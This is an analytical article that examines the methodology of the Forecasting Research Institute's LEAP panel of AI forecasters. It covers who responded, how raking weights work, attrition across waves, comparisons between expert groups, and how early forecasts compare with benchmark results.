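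About 15% of conference authors answered Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, but that survey required only one sitting, while FRI asks panelists for 30 to 40 minutes roughly every month for years. The acceptance rate in industry is less than half that of any other group, even though FRI almost tripled the industry sampling frame. Employers may restrict what staff can say about unreleased systems, and $2,000 a year is probably worth less to an engineer at a leading AI company than to a think-tank researcher.

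### Which invitees were likelier to join

A low response rate causes little bias if the people who accept and the people who decline would make similar forecasts. FRI doesn't know what the decliners would have forecast, but it can compare the two groups' backgrounds as an indirect check.

| Characteristic | Invitees | First-wave respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
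| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Have a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Affiliated with Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

Most of the differences are small. Murphy and colleagues also see no clear difference in academic prominence. Respondents from the list of most-cited computer scientists average 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for everyone invited from it.

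The last two rows are another matter. Taken at face value, they imply that people with ties to Effective Altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as other invitees. Employees of top AI labs were only about 40% as likely as everyone else. (By "top AI labs", FRI means the ten labs behind the 20 models trained with the most computation.)

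FRI's definition of EA affiliation is deliberately broad. A person counts if any of these is true:

- They or their employer have, or once had, funding ties to EA.
- They publicly endorse EA.
- They describe themselves as affiliated with or adjacent to it.
- Their work focuses on EA, AI safety, global catastrophic risks or existential risks.

Murphy and colleagues intended the 28% as an upper bound, so it can include panelists who wouldn't call themselves effective altruists. For example, someone who thinks the movement's worries about AI are overblown could count because their think tank once received a grant. FRI's staff would presumably count too, since Open Philanthropy, which funds LEAP, is the largest donor associated with the movement.

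A broad definition inflates both percentages, so it doesn't explain why one is twice the other. Part of the gap might exist because the 14% describes the initial frame, while the respondents may include people FRI found later through referrals or extra invitations to think tanks. Part might also exist because FRI knows more about people who enrolled than about people who ignored its emails, and so misses some of the ties among those who declined. Still, people who already worry about advanced AI may well be keener to spend several hours a year forecasting it.

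### How raking works

FRI corrects these imbalances by raking, which Murphy and colleagues describe as the standard approach in public polling. FRI gives each respondent a weight and adjusts the weights, one characteristic at a time, until the weighted sample matches eight targets.

| Characteristic | Target |
|---|---|
| Expert group | 25% each for computer science, economics, industry and policy |
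| Effective Altruism | 15% affiliated |
| Top AI lab | 18% affiliated |
| Years of experience | 43% up to 10; 24% 11–15; 13% 16–20; 20% 21 or more |
| Age | 16% 18–29; 56% 30–44; 23% 45–64; 5% 65 or over |
| Gender | 78% men; 20% women; 2% non-binary or self-described |
| Continent | 60% North America; 23% Europe; 14% Asia; 3% elsewhere |
| Education | 75% with a postgraduate degree |

If 28 of 100 respondents have EA ties and the target share is 14%, each of the 28 gets a weight of 14/28 = 0.5, and each of the other 72 gets 86/72 ≈ 1.19. The weights still add up to 100.

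Raking then adjusts for lab employment. If half of the eight lab employees have EA ties, their weights after the first step add up to 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1.19 = 6.76. To raise that total to 18, raking multiplies each of their weights by 18/6.76, or about 2.66, and everyone else's by about 0.88. Without the first step, each lab employee would get a weight of 18/8 = 2.25 and everyone else 82/92 ≈ 0.89.

Lab employees now make up 18% of the weighted sample, but the EA share has risen from 14% to about 15.9%, because four of the people whose weights rose have EA ties. The procedure therefore corrects the EA share again and keeps cycling through the characteristics until the corrections become negligible. After the first two steps, a lab employee without EA ties counts about seven times as much as someone with EA ties who works elsewhere.

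After weighting, 12% of FRI's first-wave sample is affiliated with EA and 16% is at top labs, close to the targets but not exactly on them. Small gaps like this can arise when a survey limits extreme weights, for example. People FRI found through referrals or later invitations also receive weights, although they played no part in setting the targets.

The 25% weight for each expert group is a choice and doesn't reflect how many such experts there are. Industry staff made up about a third of the initial frame and policy researchers about a fifth. Equal weights stop the large policy group from dominating the results, but also give a quarter of the total weight to people who work in the AI industry. Many of these industry respondents presumably own shares in the companies whose progress they are forecasting. Murphy and colleagues present LEAP as free from the financial incentives that may distort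 industry leaders' public statements, which is true of much of the panel but probably not of these respondents.

### What weighting cannot repair

Raking assumes that, within each category, the people who answered resemble the people who didn't, which is a strong assumption for lab employees. At most 27 first-wave respondents worked at a top lab (8% of no more than 339), and weighting counts them as about 16% of the experts. If the lab employees who expect the fastest progress were too busy to join, or too worried about confidentiality, giving more weight to their colleagues will not recover the missing views. Some lab employees who did join also skip the questions on which they have inside information.

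Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their targets might not capture all the variation in opinion, but point out that weighting hardly changes the results. They compared the weighted and unweighted medians for each forecast in the first three waves, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the unweighted forecasts to compare questions in different units. For experts, the median shift was zero in every wave. The largest shifts were −0.38 standard deviations, in the second wave, and +0.28, in the third.

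On a few forecasts, the weighting shifts the result about as much as the typical gap between experts and the public in the first three waves, which would be about 0.29 standard deviations if forecasts followed a bell curve. Shifts this large are exceptions. In the first and third waves, half of all shifts lay between roughly −0.09 and +0.01.

This is good evidence that the surplus of EA-affiliated respondents did not drive the early headline results. If they had forecast very differently from everyone else, halving their weight should have moved more of the medians.

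The small shifts are much weaker evidence about the people who stayed away. Weighting removes nonresponse bias only when the characteristics it uses are related to people's forecasts. If age, employer and EA ties have little to do with what respondents expect from AI, adjusting for them does little to correct for characteristics that do matter, such as how impressed someone already is by the technology. The shifts would be small whether the panel was unbiased or FRI had weighted on the wrong characteristics. Medians also tend to change little when many people give the same round number.

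The test covers only the first three waves, which were about the speed of progress, AI in science, and adoption. In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. EA affiliation probably matters more for this question, because FRI's definition includes people who study these risks for a living. The weights' small effect on questions about electricity or drug sales is therefore a poor guide to their effect on this forecast.

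### Whether the mix of experts matters

The balance between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers would matter little if the four groups made the same forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts, 408 comparisons in all, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 (7.8%). At their 5% threshold, about 20 would be expected by chance alone. They conclude that the groups largely predict similar futures, and that their results cast doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and company employees optimistic.

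The groups may differ more than this suggests, because small groups make differences harder to detect. In the second wave, 60 economists and 57 industry staff took part. By the usual formula for the test that Murphy and colleagues used, a gap between groups of that size must be about 21 percentage points on Cliff's δ to be statistically significant. The typical gap between experts and the public is 16 points, so economists and industry staff could differ by that much and most of the tests would not detect it. Murphy and colleagues note that these comparisons have less statistical power than those using the whole panel.

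The separate 2026 study of AI's economic effects, by several of the same researchers, is only a partial check on LEAP's economists. The two studies probably approached many of the same people, so agreement between them is less informative than agreement between independent samples. The 2026 study accepted economists who work on AI, growth or technology if they had at least 300 citations or a post at a top-100 institution. LEAP's filter for most of its economists was 400 citations or a top-50 institution, so almost anyone who passed it would also have met the other study's citation or institution requirement.

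### Who stayed

The Forecasting Research Institute reports each group's turnout in the second wave, and Murphy and colleagues report the percentage fall from the second wave to the third. The third-wave numbers below are calculated from those figures.

| Group | Answered any of the first three waves | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 60 |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 57 | 54 |
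| Economists | 68 | 60 | 59 |
| AI policy experts | 119 | 97 | 90 |
| **All experts** | **339** | **277** | **263** |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Members of the public | 1,400 | 1,022 | 983 |

Murphy and colleagues write that the number of experts fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. The 23% cannot be right for experts alone, because it would mean that about 360 experts answered the first wave, when only 339 answered at least one of the three. Both percentages fit the numbers for all participants, most of whom are members of the public. The number of experts probably fell by at most 18% and then by about 5%.

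Industry staff were the least likely experts to accept and the least likely to keep answering. Of the industry staff who ever took part, 75% answered the second wave, compared with 88% of the economists and 97% of the superforecasters. The published medians don't show this drop-off because the groups are weighted equally, so the industry group counts for a quarter however few people remain in it. As people leave, each remaining answer carries more weight and the group's forecast becomes noisier.

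The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counted 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first wave and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026. At most 399 people from these two groups completed the first wave, so at least 66% of them returned about nine months later. That is a respectable rate for a survey that takes most people over half an hour. If nearly all the superforecasters returned, about 210 of the 264 were experts. FRI's summaries of the latest waves give forecasts by group but not turnout, and they do not mention any new recruitment.

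Attrition also affects what FRI can learn from repeated questions. FRI compared the same people's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, but those who had lost interest in AI may have been more likely to leave the panel. The average change was also small compared with individual changes. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point on the scale, and 11% lowered it by more than that.

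### Accuracy so far

As questions resolve, FRI plans to compare the accuracy of experts, superforecasters and the public, and to compare the four expert groups with one another. It also plans to show forecasters their own records and see whether they improve. The early evidence is more informative about the panel as a whole than about which group to trust.

One comes from the fourth wave's question about LiveCodeBench Pro, on which GPT-5.2 reached the median expert's 2030 forecast before the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had published the results. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected only 14% for 2026. But a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by the end of 2030, so some individuals may prove much closer than the median.

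In the eighth wave, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time it takes a human expert. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR, which runs the benchmark, measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median.

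In the second wave, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All the expert groups, the superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers, so a different mix of respondents would hardly have changed the result. Individuals disagreed far more than groups did. For 2027, a quarter of experts gave 3% or less, while a tenth gave about 45% or more.

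One respondent named the Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture as especially well suited to exploration with AI. Another, a mathematician, wrote that current systems did not seem capable of such creative work.

An AI-assisted solution published before the end of 2027 might not resolve the question as "yes" for that year. Many respondents who gave low forecasts assumed, as Mayland did, that the Clay Mathematics Institute would first have to recognise the solution, after its two-year wait. The institute took more than seven years to award the only prize it has given, and a similar delay would also run past 2030.

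The scores depend heavily on which reading applies. If the question resolves as "no" for 2027, the median expert, who gave 10%, gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01, while someone who gave 50% because they expected a proof gets 0.25. If it resolves as "yes", the median expert gets 0.81 and the other forecaster still gets 0.25. So the accuracy prize could go to people who read the institute's rules closely but badly underestimated what AI would do in mathematics.
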